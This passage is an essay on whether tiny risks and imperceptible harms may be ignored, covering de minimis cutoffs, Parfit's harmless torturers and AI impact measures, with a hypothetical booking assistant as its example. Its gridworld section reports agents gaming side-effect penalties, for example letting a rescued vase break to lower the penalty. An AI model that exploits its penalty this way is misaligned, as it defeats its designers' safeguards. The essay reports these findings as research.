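The disjunction problem becomes less severe, but doesn't go away, if we ignore the least likely outcomes only while their *combined* probability stays below the cutoff. How much risk Smith can ignore still depends on how he lists the outcomes. He couldn't ignore both kinds of asbestos, because together they exceed 1 in 15,000, but he could ignore one of them, which halves the risk he counts. If he divided the asbestos into a hundred equally likely varieties, he could ignore about two-thirds of the risk.

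Beckstead and Thomas describe a version without this defect, which they call tail discounting. The agent ranks outcomes from worst to best instead of by probability. Except to break ties, it ignores an outcome if the chance of that outcome or anything worse is no greater than the cutoff. It treats the best outcomes the same way, using the chance of that outcome or anything better. The chance of asbestos dust or anything worse is 1 in 10,000 however Smith divides it, so he always has to count that risk.

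Beckstead and Thomas do not endorse tail discounting, which ignores probabilities below some cutoff, because it gives strange results near that cutoff. Improving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the cutoff is no better than improving a single life with a probability just above it. An agent that discounts this way would also rather accept a chance just below the cutoff of 10⁸⁰ people suffering for a year than a chance just above it of one person suffering for an hour.

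Tail discounting also fails to prevent the long shots it was meant to rule out. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each later swap offers ten times as many years at 99.9% of the previous chance. After 50,000 swaps, the chance of getting anything is less than one in 10²¹.

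A person who follows tail discounting with a cutoff of 1 in 100,000 stops after the 11,507th exchange. By then they have traded a guaranteed year of life for about a 1 in 100,000 chance of a much longer one, and will almost certainly die at once. A higher cutoff would stop the exchanges sooner, but it would also exclude more risks that people ought to consider. Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory has some problem of this kind. A theory that approves every exchange is reckless, and one that rejects an exchange is timid, since it turns down an enormously larger prize to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only alternative is to deny that "better than" carries over from one exchange to the next, so that each ticket could be better than the one before it without the last being better than the first.

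Petra Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, adds that people who discount small probabilities can be exploited because they violate a principle called Independence. Under this principle, someone who prefers one prize to another should also prefer a 10% chance of the first to a 10% chance of the second.

Ignoring small probabilities could cost an agent money. Suppose an agent ignores any probability below 1 in 100,000. It prefers a ticket with a 1-in-50,000 chance of $10 million, worth $200 on average, to $10 in cash. But if it has only a 10% chance of receiving the ticket, its chance of the $10 million is 1 in 500,000, which it ignores. It therefore pays 50 cents to exchange that chance for a 10% chance of $10. If it wins the $10, it pays another dollar to exchange it for the ticket, and ends up with what it would have had anyway, minus $1.50. If it doesn't win, it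 has lost 50 cents.

An agent could foresee the second exchange and refuse the first. But it would have to predict its own later choices, and a cutoff is supposed to make decisions simpler.

### Two paints for a playground

Lundgren and Stefánsson object to any rule that leaves a risk out completely. Suppose a risk analyst has to rank two paints for a playground by their effects on health. One is harmless. The other is identical except that it can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition, and the chance that such a child will come to the playground is below the cutoff. An analyst who ignores that chance will rank the paints as equal, although the harmless one is obviously better.

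A rule that ignores very small probabilities violates a principle called dominance. Under this principle, a rational person should prefer an option that turns out at least as well as another in every possible case and better in at least one. The rule gives an agent no reason to take a safety measure against a very unlikely harm, even when the measure has no downside.

The natural fix is to use ignored outcomes as tie-breakers, so that the analyst chooses the harmless paint when everything else is equal. This solves the paint example but does not prevent every violation of dominance, as *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* points out. Suppose a prize draw offers a 1-in-10,000 chance of $1 million, worth $100 on average, and the cutoff is 1 in 15,000. If the organisers add a dollar to the prize for half of the winning tickets, there are two possible prizes, $1,000,000 and $1,000,001, each with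 a probability of 1 in 20,000. An agent that deletes improbable outcomes ignores both prizes and values the improved draw at nothing, so it prefers the original. The tie-breaker doesn't apply because the agent doesn't value the two draws equally.

### Ignoring what is abnormal

Smith proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes instead of improbable ones. He calls an outcome abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A delay on a bus ride that normally takes 20 minutes is abnormal because something must have caused it, such as a breakdown or roadworks, but losing a poker hand with three of a kind isn't, because the opponent only needs to be lucky.

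Every outcome gets a degree of abnormality, starting at 0 for the most normal. The agent ignores outcomes above a chosen degree and averages the rest using their ordinary probabilities. Probability therefore affects only how much weight each remaining outcome gets, not whether the agent considers it.

To explain why one of two things happened, it is enough to explain either, so "blue or brown asbestos" has the same degree of abnormality as the less abnormal of the two. So if an agent must consider an outcome, it must also consider at least one of the parts into which that outcome is divided. It may be able to ignore some of the others, but Smith proves that beyond a certain level of detail, further division no longer changes the answer.

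His theory also rules out ignoring the death lottery. Some ticket must be drawn, and no draw would need more explanation than any other, so every result has degree 0. A fatal accident on a short drive would need an explanation, such as brake failure, so the driver may ignore the risk of one.

But degrees of abnormality do not add up, and Smith admits that this may be a problem. Suppose 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, which will collapse if any of them fails. Engineers have tested them all, so the failure of any one would need a special explanation. If each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the roof has an 18% chance of collapsing. Yet the collapse is as abnormal as the failure of a single support, so a person deciding whether to live there might be allowed to ignore it. Smith leaves this problem open, but notes that an ordinary probability cutoff does no better if someone divides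 the collapse into enough separate outcomes. Tail discounting does better because it counts the full 18% however the collapse is divided.

The roof example is important for anything that acts often. If the booking assistant strands one guest in a million, each case may need a special explanation, but at a million bookings a day it strands about one guest every day.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, raise three objections to Smith's theory:

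- It violates dominance, because a child with a sufficiently abnormal condition creates the same problem with the playground paint as a child with a rare one.
- It lets people ignore dangers that they could cheaply prevent. Addison's disease and an underactive thyroid are abnormal and can kill, but both have fairly cheap treatments.
- It may exclude the worst dangers because they are the worst. Some radon in a house is normal in certain regions, whereas an extreme level is abnormal as well as more harmful.

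Smith's reply, *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, proposes breaking ties by expected utility. Smith shows that this removes the violations of dominance, provided the agent ignores the same states of the world for every option. The dollar added to the winning tickets then causes no violation, because the agent decides whether to ignore the draw of a particular ticket, not a prize of a particular size.

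Smith answers the other two objections by saying that abnormality depends on the evidence. Lyme disease would need a special explanation in someone with no symptoms and no known tick bite, and he thinks such a person may ignore the possibility when booking a holiday. A rash or a bite would change that. Similarly, if a homeowner knows only that radon levels are low on average, a high level needs no special explanation, so the homeowner has to consider it. A high level would need a special explanation if tests had found the building materials safe.

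This is a good answer about radon, but it limits the theory's usefulness. Regulators' cutoffs depend mostly on statistics, such as an estimate that a dye causes cancer in one person in a million. If statistics alone do not make an outcome abnormal, Smith's theory probably doesn't justify ignoring the dye's risk.

Smith accepts that his theory sometimes permits people to ignore a small chance of catastrophe. In his example, one route to a grocery shop passes diplomatic buildings, so taking it makes a driver slightly more likely to hit an envoy's car, wreck urgent negotiations and start a nuclear war. He thinks shoppers should decide by distance and prices. Lundgren and Stefánsson think the most extreme risks should never count as *de minimis*. A shopper can reasonably side with Smith, but the builders of a system that makes millions of such trips would need a better reason to ignore the risk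 than that it seems far-fetched on each trip.

### One town or the whole country?

Lundgren and Stefánsson's main argument against cutoffs is that no single probability is negligible for groups of every size, so the cutoff has to depend on the context. In a world of 10²⁰ people, a lifetime risk of death of one in a trillion would cause about 100 million deaths. A risk of 1 in 10,000 sounds much worse, but in a community of 100 people the expected number of deaths is only 0.01.

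That leads to a dilemma over which context to use. If people apply the cutoff locally, they can ignore a death that is almost certain, as in the example of the 5,000 towns. The reason to ignore small risks is that they probably won't make a difference, but together, across all the towns, they almost certainly will.

To apply the cutoff globally, people would need to know far more than anyone does. A regulator assessing a new chemical would have to consider everyone it might ever affect, including people not yet born, together with all the other chemicals approved later. Even a perfectly rational regulator might be unable to do this if the future isn't settled yet. A global cutoff also saves no effort, since the regulator has to work out the total before ignoring any part of it. And if decision makers may choose between the local and the global view, whether a given risk is negligible will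 depend on their choice.

Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defend the principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". They point out that the debate has mostly treated risk as a matter of probability, and they also consider views of risk that emphasise uncertainty. Two probabilities can be equal even when one rests on much better knowledge. Lundgren and Stefánsson illustrate this with two coins, one known to be fair and one with either two heads or two tails. The chance of heads is 50% for both, but anyone would be more confident of that number for the fair coin.

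Ignoring a small risk would be sensible only when the estimate is reliable. But *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) suggests that this condition doesn't resolve the dilemma of choosing between a local and a global cutoff. Even if people in all 5,000 towns knew that the risk was exactly one in a million, each town could still ignore its share of the five expected deaths.

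The global half of the dilemma seems weaker than the local half, because regulators and auditors have found levels in between. The International Atomic Energy Agency set a limit for each type of activity that left room for other sources of radiation, rather than trying to predict everyone's lifetime exposure. An auditor likewise gives each subsidiary a limit without knowing what errors the others contain. Such limits depend on a rough guess about how many other sources there are, and the guess may be wrong. But ordinary people can make such a guess, and using it avoids the worst result of judging each town alone.

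### Does any moral theory contain a cutoff?

Adler asks whether any major moral theory supports the use of a cutoff by a perfectly rational and conscientious official. He concludes that none of the theories he can assess does.

He starts with theories that judge acts by their consequences. For any possible event, such as a flood, the expected value of a policy has two parts:

*(chance of a flood × value if it floods) + (chance of no flood × value if it does not)*

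As a flood becomes less likely, the weight it should get in a decision shrinks gradually, without suddenly dropping to zero. An official who ignored unlikely floods would usually reach about the same answer as one who counted them. But the answer would sometimes be wrong, and an official who could do the calculation without any time or effort would have no reason to accept even a rare mistake.

Theories based on rights might seem to support a cutoff better, because driving to work plausibly does not violate the rights of every pedestrian along the way. Adler's counterexample is a person who plays Russian roulette for thrills, using a bomb with a one-in-10-million chance of exploding near someone else. If it explodes, the player has surely wronged the victim, despite the tiny risk. Adler thinks the drive is different because it has benefits. A right can allow for benefits without any cutoff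 if it forbids people to impose risks unless the benefits are some large multiple of the expected harm.

He illustrates this with a polluting factory process that costs less than a cleaner one but causes additional deaths. He values each death at $6 million.

| Process | Expected deaths a year | Cost of the deaths | Savings | Savings divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | $60 million | $70 million | 1.2 |
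| Risk 100 times lower | 0.1 | $0.6 million | $70 million | 117 |
| Risk and savings both 100 times lower | 0.1 | $0.6 million | $0.7 million | 1.2 |

If the savings have to be, say, ten times the cost, only the process in the middle row is permissible. The process in the bottom row saves too little, but because it imposes the same small risk, a cutoff based on risk alone would permit both or neither.

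Adler also considers theories that derive moral rules from an imaginary contract. If the parties maximise expected utility, they have no reason to adopt a cutoff. If they follow John Rawls and choose the option with the best worst case, they have to consider even the least likely disasters. Adler leaves some other versions unresolved, such as contracts between altruistic people.

Real officials, unlike ideal ones, have limited time and cannot list every possible future. Adler thinks this might justify some cutoffs. Officials can shorten an analysis by ignoring improbable scientific models, or by using a quick test to pick out the larger risks for a full calculation. But saving effort is not enough to justify a cutoff, because an official could save even more by tossing a coin or by refusing to investigate any cancer risk below 1 in 10. A cutoff can also exclude many outcomes that are each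 unlikely, even when at least one of them is quite likely to happen.

Adler's difficulty is telling a good shortcut from a bad one. A shortcut is worth using if the effort it saves outweighs the mistakes it causes. An official who checked this with a full calculation would first have to work out which policy that calculation recommends, and by then the shortcut could no longer save any effort. The economic theory of when to gather more information has the same problem, because it requires the official to repeat the full calculation for every possible finding. Adler concludes that some cutoffs are probably justified, but that nobody has shown which ones.

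A cutoff might also restrain careless or biased officials, as a speed limit restrains drivers. Adler doubts it, because experts often dispute whether a risk exceeds one in a million, whereas anyone with a radar gun can check whether a car is exceeding 55 miles an hour.

His argument about effort applies best to a person who makes a decision once. The designers of the booking assistant could spend $10,000 on a full study of one cutoff and then use it for a million bookings a day. Spread over the first day's bookings, the study would cost one cent each, and later bookings would add nothing to that cost. The designers could also fully assess a random sample of the effects that the assistant ignored, to estimate how much harm the cutoff allowed. They would still have to decide which effects the study should cover, and Adler's theory of how to choose them does not exist yet.

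## Is an act wrong if its own effect is too small to notice?

Smith's driver ignores the risk of a fatal accident because it will probably never happen. The booking assistant's needless message is certain to take a second of somebody's time, and the only reason to ignore that loss is that it is so small. Since the 1970s philosophers have argued about whether anyone may ignore an effect because it is small, mostly using invented cases in which the victim can't notice the effect.

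### One bean from every plate

In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village of 100 tribesmen at lunchtime. Each bandit eats one man's lunch. When they return the next week, they have moral qualms, but they notice that each lunch is 100 baked beans and that the pleasure from one bean is too small to detect. So each bandit takes one bean from every plate. They leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), but the tribesmen are as hungry as they were the week before.

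Glover would count each undetectable harm as a fraction of a detectable one instead of as zero. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes, applies this to the bandits. Each bandit takes 100 beans in all, enough for one lunch, so he does as much harm as in the first raid.

Parfit (1984) uses a rescue case in *Reasons and Persons* to show that dividing a joint effect into equal shares can give the wrong answer. A flood has trapped 100 miners, and four people have volunteered to work the lift that will save them, which needs only their combined weight. A fifth person could join them or save ten other people alone. If all five rescuers get credit for 20 lives each, the fifth should join, since 20 is more than ten, and the ten others die needlessly. Parfit therefore compares what happens if a person acts with what would have happened otherwise. Both methods give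 the same answer for the bandits, because each bandit who stays at home leaves 100 more beans in the village.

### The harmless torturers

Parfit rejects the belief that effects too small for anyone to notice can never make an act wrong. He sets aside harms that people notice without knowing the cause, such as a cancer caused by a dose of radiation years earlier. Hansson's undetectable cancers are harms of this kind, because the patients notice that they are ill.

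In Parfit's best-known case, 1,000 torturers have one victim each. Every day each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine 1,000 times. The victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes, but by the end the pain is severe. Then the torturers change their routine, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the 1,000 machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Anyone who gives unnoticeable effects no weight has to conclude that none of the torturers now does wrong.

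Parfit adapts a second case from Glover, this one about benefits. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, intensely thirsty. A thousand other people each have a pint of water, which they can pour into a cart that will share it equally among the men, so each pint adds a thousandth of a pint to every man's drink. Suppose that once 100 people have contributed, no wounded man could notice the effect of one more pint. Clearly, the other 900 should still pour in theirs.

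One explanation is that pain can become slightly better or worse without the sufferer noticing. If it could not, 101 pints would leave the men as thirsty as 100, 102 would leave them as thirsty as 101, and so on up to 1,000. A full pint each would then relieve their thirst no better than a tenth of a pint, which is absurd. The only other way to avoid this conclusion is to deny that "at least as bad as" carries over from one step to the next. If pain can change unnoticed, each torturer adds a little to the pain of 1,000 people, which adds up to as much pain as he used to inflict on one person.

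Parfit's other explanation, which does not depend on unnoticed pain, is that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act by itself harms nobody. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither of them made a difference, but together they killed him. To avoid counting every bystander as guilty, Parfit limits the set to the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. What people know also matters. Someone who arrives with a pint of water and sees that the cart is full has no reason to add it, because it would only overflow.

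The two explanations lead to different verdicts when only one torturer turns up for work. His victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes, about as bad as 500 turns of the switch would cause. He turns every switch once, knowing that nobody will feel it and that no other torturer will add to it. Parfit is inclined to think he acts wrongly, but knows many people who disagree, so he prefers to base his argument on what groups do together.

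Parfit's everyday example is a commuter who drives instead of taking the bus. Driving saves the commuter some time but delays 1,000 other people by two seconds each, a total of about 33 minutes. If most people drive, everyone loses a lot of time every day. Parfit thinks common-sense morality suits small communities, where anyone who does great harm gives somebody grounds for serious complaint. Nobody has such grounds against the commuter. In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) raises the same question about the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, which killed and injured people and also exposed many others to slight, allegedly imperceptible harms.

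### One purchase in a hundred

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, tries to show that such acts are wrong without appealing to groups. He is a consequentialist, meaning he judges acts by their results, and he finds it unclear what a group's duty requires of one member. He also doubts that pain can get worse without feeling worse. He argues that somebody's act must make a noticeable difference, but that the person acting seldom knows whose.

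Suppose a shop reorders a product in crates of 100. Ninety-nine purchases out of 100 change nothing, and the remaining one triggers an order for 100 more units. A customer who has no idea how many the shop has sold can calculate:

*expected units ordered = (99/100 × 0) + (1/100 × 100) = 1*

One unit is also the average effect of a purchase, because 10,000 purchases lead to 100 orders of 100 units each. The size of the crate makes no difference. With crates of 5,000, a customer would have a 1-in-5,000 chance of triggering an order for 5,000 units, so the expected effect would still be one unit. Kagan's example is a butcher who sells factory-farmed chickens. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating it, the customer should not buy one, even though the purchase will most likely change nothing.

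Strictly, the hundredth customer has no special responsibility. If the shop sells exactly 100 units in a day, it would not have placed the order had any one of the 100 customers stayed away. If it sells 167, no customer made a difference, because the shop would have ordered one crate after 166 sales too. A customer therefore makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 100, and a customer with no information should again put the chance of this at one in 100.

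The same reasoning applies to a lost second. Suppose a receptionist is walking to a station where a train leaves every ten minutes, and reading a needless message delays her by one second. She will nearly always catch the same train, but there is a one-in-600 chance that the delay makes her miss it and wait another 600 seconds, so the expected delay is one second. If she reads the message while she has nothing else to do, she may lose nothing.

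### Knowing too much about the shop

Kagan accepts that his argument fails for a customer who knows enough about other people's purchases. If a shopper knows from a reliable source that 166 other people will buy the product today, one more purchase has no expected effect on the order. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that real customers often have information like this.

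He imagines Richard, who prints cheap paper T-shirts in his basement. Richard has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month for many years, and he prints 20,000 at the start of every month. He will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000 this month. A purchase could therefore trigger 5,000 extra shirts only if customers buy exactly 18,000 others that month. If monthly sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance of that is about one in 80 billion. The expected effect of buying a shirt is then about 0.00000006 extra shirts, far less than one.

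Budolfson thinks supply chains for meat are similar. Wholesalers and shops always have some surplus, which they can sell for dog food, and this surplus absorbs small changes in demand. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) quotes a related objection that Julia Nefsky made earlier, in 2011. She thought a factory farm probably produces as much as it can, so if one butcher orders less, the distributor may look for another client.

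Hedden replies in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that slack moves the thresholds without removing them. If slack puts them further apart, crossing one has a larger effect. To show that a purchase has almost no expected effect, a customer would need to know roughly where the thresholds are and how close sales are to them. Budolfson gives those facts about Richard, but nobody knows them about the world's chicken farms. Hedden adds that a farmer who ignores a fall in profits this year may still leave the business later.

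Isaacs and colleagues use market evidence to estimate the effect of buying one chicken. According to one estimate they cite, if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would produce about 760,000 more, an average of 0.76 per purchase. A single purchase can have a much smaller effect only if others among the million have a larger one. Spread over a week, a million extra purchases come to fewer than three per supermarket, so it would be strange if the first were far less effective than the rest. Their second argument assumes that a customer expects national consumption of 9.6 billion chickens a year, with a standard deviation of 10 million. Even if production responds to demand in large jumps, this customer cannot tell where the next jump is, and the expected effect of one purchase is at least 0.68 chickens.

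They also answer the point about surplus. A shop that always orders 1,000 more chickens than it expects to sell wastes many of them, but its orders still rise and fall with its sales. If messages between shops and farms often get lost, the losses reduce the average effect of a million purchases and the expected effect of one by the same proportion.

Budolfson is right that the expected effect need not equal the average, and Richard's customers do nothing wrong by buying his T-shirts. For chickens, though, Isaacs and colleagues have better evidence than he does. Neither side gives shoppers a reason to treat a purchase as harmless merely because it is one of millions.

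### Must somebody feel the difference?

A shop orders another crate at a definite moment, but a torture machine does not seem to have a definite setting at which the pain increases, so Kagan needs a separate argument for the machine.

He imagines asking the victim "are you in pain?" at every setting from 0 to 1,000. The victim says no at 0 and yes at 1,000. If no setting felt different from the one before, the victim would give the same answer at both ends, so at least one step must feel different. The change may be slight. For example, the victim might report mild discomfort 11 times out of 100 instead of 10, and overlook the difference when comparing the two settings directly. A torturer who does not know which steps the victims will feel is in the same position as the shopper.

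According to Hedden, Nefsky accused Kagan of merely dismissing an old paradox. Adding one grain of sand never seems to turn something that is not a heap into a heap, yet enough grains make one. Similarly, perhaps no single turn of the switch takes the victim from no pain to pain.

Hedden answers that the paradox depends on vague words, such as "heap" and "painful", whereas "exactly as painful as" is precise. If every setting were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first. Since it isn't, some turn of the switch must change how much the victim hurts, whether or not the victim can tell. Similarly, two objects can differ in temperature even when a thermometer gives the same reading for both. This is close to Parfit's view that pain can worsen unnoticed, and it seems more secure than Kagan's appeal to what victims report.

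Hedden does allow for cases without a trigger. Two outcomes may be so hard to compare that neither is better, yet they are not equally good. A series could then get worse overall without any single step being worse than the last. The abstract of *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* goes further and allows that there may be no fact about whether one contribution played any part in the harm.

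Nefsky's own solution, given in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), is that an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference to it, provided that the contribution is not superfluous. On a natural reading, pouring a pint into a cart helps if the cart is half-empty but not if it is full.

### Fifteen minutes of football

Glover, Parfit and Kagan think small effects should count. Other philosophers think some small burdens should not count against a grave one, however many people bear them.

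In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon describes an accident at a television station during a World Cup match. Equipment has fallen on a technician called Jones, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, his colleagues would have to stop the broadcast for 15 minutes. If they wait an hour until the match ends, his injury will get no worse, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million. He compares people's objections one at a time, and no viewer's objection to missing 15 minutes of football is nearly as strong as Jones's objection to an hour of shocks.

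Frances Kamm makes a similar point about ties. Suppose a doctor can save only one of two strangers, and saving the second would also cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the doctor should ignore the sore throat when choosing and give both strangers an equal chance.

Alex Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) starts from two common judgments: people should save a large number from being permanently bedridden before saving one person from death, but should save one person from death before sparing any number a very minor harm. He proposes adding up only claims strong enough to be relevant to the strongest competing claim. On his test, a claim is relevant if someone could permissibly avoid that harm to themselves instead of saving a stranger from the larger one. A person may let a stranger die to avoid being permanently bedridden, but not to avoid a headache,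 so only the first harm can be added up against a death.

Alastair Norcross defends the opposite conclusion in *Comparing Harms* (1997), that enough headaches can outweigh a life. A lower national speed limit would save some lives every year and make many journeys slightly longer, but most people do not think the government has to impose one. They seem to accept some deaths for the sake of a great many small conveniences. Norcross also argues by steps. One death is less bad than enough slightly lesser injuries, each of those injuries is less bad than a larger number of slightly milder ones, and so on down to headaches. To avoid his conclusion, his opponents must reject one of the steps or deny that "worse than" carries over from step to step. Voorhoeve's theory has a related drawback, which he accepts. Under it, which of two groups someone should help can depend on whether a third group also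 needs help.

Scanlon's defenders can reply that every driver runs a slight risk of death but also enjoys faster journeys, so each may find the higher limit worthwhile. Jones gets no such benefit in return. The reply is reasonable for drivers, but weaker for people who bear the risk without the benefit, such as pedestrians who never drive.

### Who bears the total?

The case of the harmless torturers does not refute Scanlon's view. The torturers' small contributions add up on the same 1,000 people, so each victim ends the day in severe pain and has a very strong objection. Stopping Jones's broadcast spreads the loss over many people, none of whom ever loses much. The views differ most about losses that stay spread out in this way.

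| View | The 1,000 torturers | The single torturer | Either a billion strangers lose a second each, or one man suffers an hour of shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticeable or trivial effects have no weight | permissible | permissible | spare the man |
| Parfit's sets of acts | wrong | not wrong on this ground | leaves the choice open |
| Kagan's expected effects | wrong | wrong, unless he knows that nobody will feel it | add up both sides and compare |
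| Scanlon's individual objections | wrong | depends on whether any victim has an objection | spare the man |

A billion seconds is about 32 years, so someone who adds up both sides may well let the man suffer. That is the best reason to hesitate before relying on totals alone, though the case of the torturers remains the strongest argument against judging acts one at a time.

Each of the other views permits a different rule for small effects. If Parfit is right that sets of acts matter, people may ignore a small effect when they have good reason to think it will not combine with others into a serious harm. If Kagan is right, they may skip the calculation when the effort is worth more than the total effects they expect to overlook. Scanlon's view supports a cutoff on each person's total loss, but not a fixed number of seconds, because whether a loss is trivial depends on what competes with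 it. Even a one-second loss counts when the alternative is just as trivial or when there is no reason to impose the loss.

Scanlon's view therefore doesn't justify the booking assistant's message either, because no one in Jones's position benefits from it. On his view, it also matters who receives the messages. If a million receptionists get one message each, they each lose a second. But a receptionist at a popular restaurant who gets 1,000 in a day loses nearly 17 minutes, more unpaid time than Troester worked on a typical evening at Starbucks.

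## How do AI systems measure side effects, and do they have a cutoff?

From about 2015, AI researchers tried to make agents measure their own effects using an *impact measure*, a formula that scores how much an AI system changes the world compared with a baseline. A high score reduces the agent's reward, which gives it a reason to avoid side effects its designers didn't anticipate. Most of this research concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much numerical reward as possible.

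### Goal minus weighted impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed that an AI system should maximise this score:

*U = u − µR*

Here *u* measures success at the task, *R* measures the impact on the rest of the world, and *µ* is the weight given to impact. A very powerful system could filter spam by shutting down the internet, which would maximize *u* but make *R* huge. Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper limit on *u* but not on *R*, so a large enough disruption outweighs any success at the task.

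Their baseline is a world in which the system never turned on. To make this a real possibility, they suggest sending the switch-on signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. *R* then compares the system's predictions for worlds where the signal did and didn't arrive.

Every act has some physical effect, so the two worlds always differ in some details. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, and round the numbers. In one version, *R* is the largest change the system makes to the probability of any combination of these values. The list leaves out the positions of single atoms, but a system that took over the world would change many of the listed facts.

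The rounding may not act as a cutoff, even though it seems to ignore any change too small to alter a rounded figure. Kagan's argument about crates shows why. Suppose the system knows that the pressure will round to 1,010 units but knows nothing about the decimals. If it raises the pressure by a hundredth of a unit, the rounded figure has a one-in-100 chance of changing. The probability of 1,010 therefore falls by 0.01, and *R* counts the fall.

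*R* leaves out effects that nobody could predict. In one of the paper's examples, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on election day. The voter chooses a different candidate because of the breakfast and decides a very close election. The result matters enormously, but before the vote neither breakfast seemed much more likely to help one candidate than the other, so the measured impact is low.

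### What would have happened otherwise?

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared several baselines in gridworlds, which are simple simulations where an agent moves between squares. It found that the choice of baseline could itself lead to bad behaviour.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the present with | What can go wrong |
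|---|---|---|
| Starting state | the world when the agent began | it takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it |
| Inaction | the world if the agent had never acted | it saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back |
| Stepwise inaction | the world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | it misses delayed harm, unless it also predicts what will happen later |

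In the sushi example, the customer is about to eat lunch, which is an irreversible change. The agent loses points for any difference from the starting state, whoever causes it, so it interferes. In the vase example, the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. An intact vase therefore differs from the inaction baseline, and the agent can reduce its penalty by letting the vase break after all. The stepwise baseline avoids both problems because it penalizes the agent for each change once, when the agent makes it.

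The designer also has to choose how to measure the distance from the baseline. One simple measure is whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues reject it because any irreversible act incurs the maximum penalty. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can break another 99 with no further penalty.

Their alternative, *relative reachability*, counts how many possible states the agent has put out of reach:

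*d = (1/N) × the sum over all N states of max(B − C, 0)*

For each state, *B* is how easily the agent could have reached it from the baseline, and *C* is how easily the agent can reach it now. In the simplest version, each is 1 if the agent can certainly reach the state and 0 if it can't. The agent's reward at each step is its task reward minus a weight times *d*.

This measure does distinguish one broken vase from a hundred, but it penalizes each additional break less than the one before. Suppose a room contains ten vases and nothing else matters. Since each vase can be intact or broken, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states, and at first the agent can reach all of them. Breaking one vase rules out the half in which that vase is intact, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the second adds 0.25, and breaking the tenth adds only about 0.001, so an agent that has already broken nine vases has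 almost no reason to spare the last one.

Alexander Turner and colleagues developed a more general measure, *attainable utility preservation*. It uses a set of other goals that the designers might have given the agent, and calculates how much each act changes the agent's ability to achieve them:

*penalty = (|V₁ − V₁′| + … + |Vₙ − Vₙ′|) / n*

Each *V* is the most the agent could achieve on one of the *n* goals from its present state, and each *V′* is the most it could have achieved from the baseline. If an act lowers one value from 10 to 9 and raises another from 20 to 23, the penalty is the average of 1 and 3, which is 2. The penalty counts increases as well as losses, which discourages the agent from gathering resources useful for many purposes. Turner's version then divides the penalty by the average value the agent could have achieved if it had done nothing. That average is 15 in this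 example, so the scaled penalty is 2/15, or about 0.13.

### The weight does a cutoff's work

None of these formulas has a cutoff. Each measures effects as finely as its description of the world allows. The agent then weighs the result against its task, and whether it goes ahead depends on how much weight the result gets.

Suppose the booking assistant earns 1 point for a successful booking, and *R* is the number of seconds of strangers' time it uses. The table shows three ways it might contact a restaurant after making a booking.

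| Contact | Gain for the task | Time taken | Score if µ = 0.001 | Score if µ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless second confirmation | 0 | 1 second | −0.001 | −0.01 |
| Confirmation that saves 1 booking in 200 | 0.005 | 1 second | +0.004 | −0.005 |
| Phone call that saves 1 booking in 20 | 0.05 | 60 seconds | −0.01 | −0.55 |

The assistant makes contact only if the score is above zero, so the time taken must be less than the gain divided by the weight. With a weight of 0.001, the useful confirmation could take up to five seconds and the phone call up to 50. The weight therefore creates a separate cutoff for each act, depending on what the act achieves. The cutoff for the useless confirmation is zero, so the assistant would not send it, although an ordinary five-second cutoff would have allowed it.

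However, a weight does not limit the total. If a million confirmations each save one booking in 200, all of them pass, and together they take a million seconds. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains that, for a given weight, some limit on impact would lead the agent to the same solution, so a designer can use the weight to express a limit.

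The earlier allowance for the booking assistant was ten hours of strangers' time a day, or 36,000 seconds. Suppose that the value of a one-second confirmation varies evenly from 0 to 0.01 points across a million bookings. The assistant should then send only the 36,000 most valuable confirmations, which it will do if the weight is 0.00964. If the number of bookings doubles and the weight stays the same, the assistant will use 72,000 seconds, twice the allowance. The designers would have to keep raising the weight as bookings increased.

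### Fragile patterns in SafeLife

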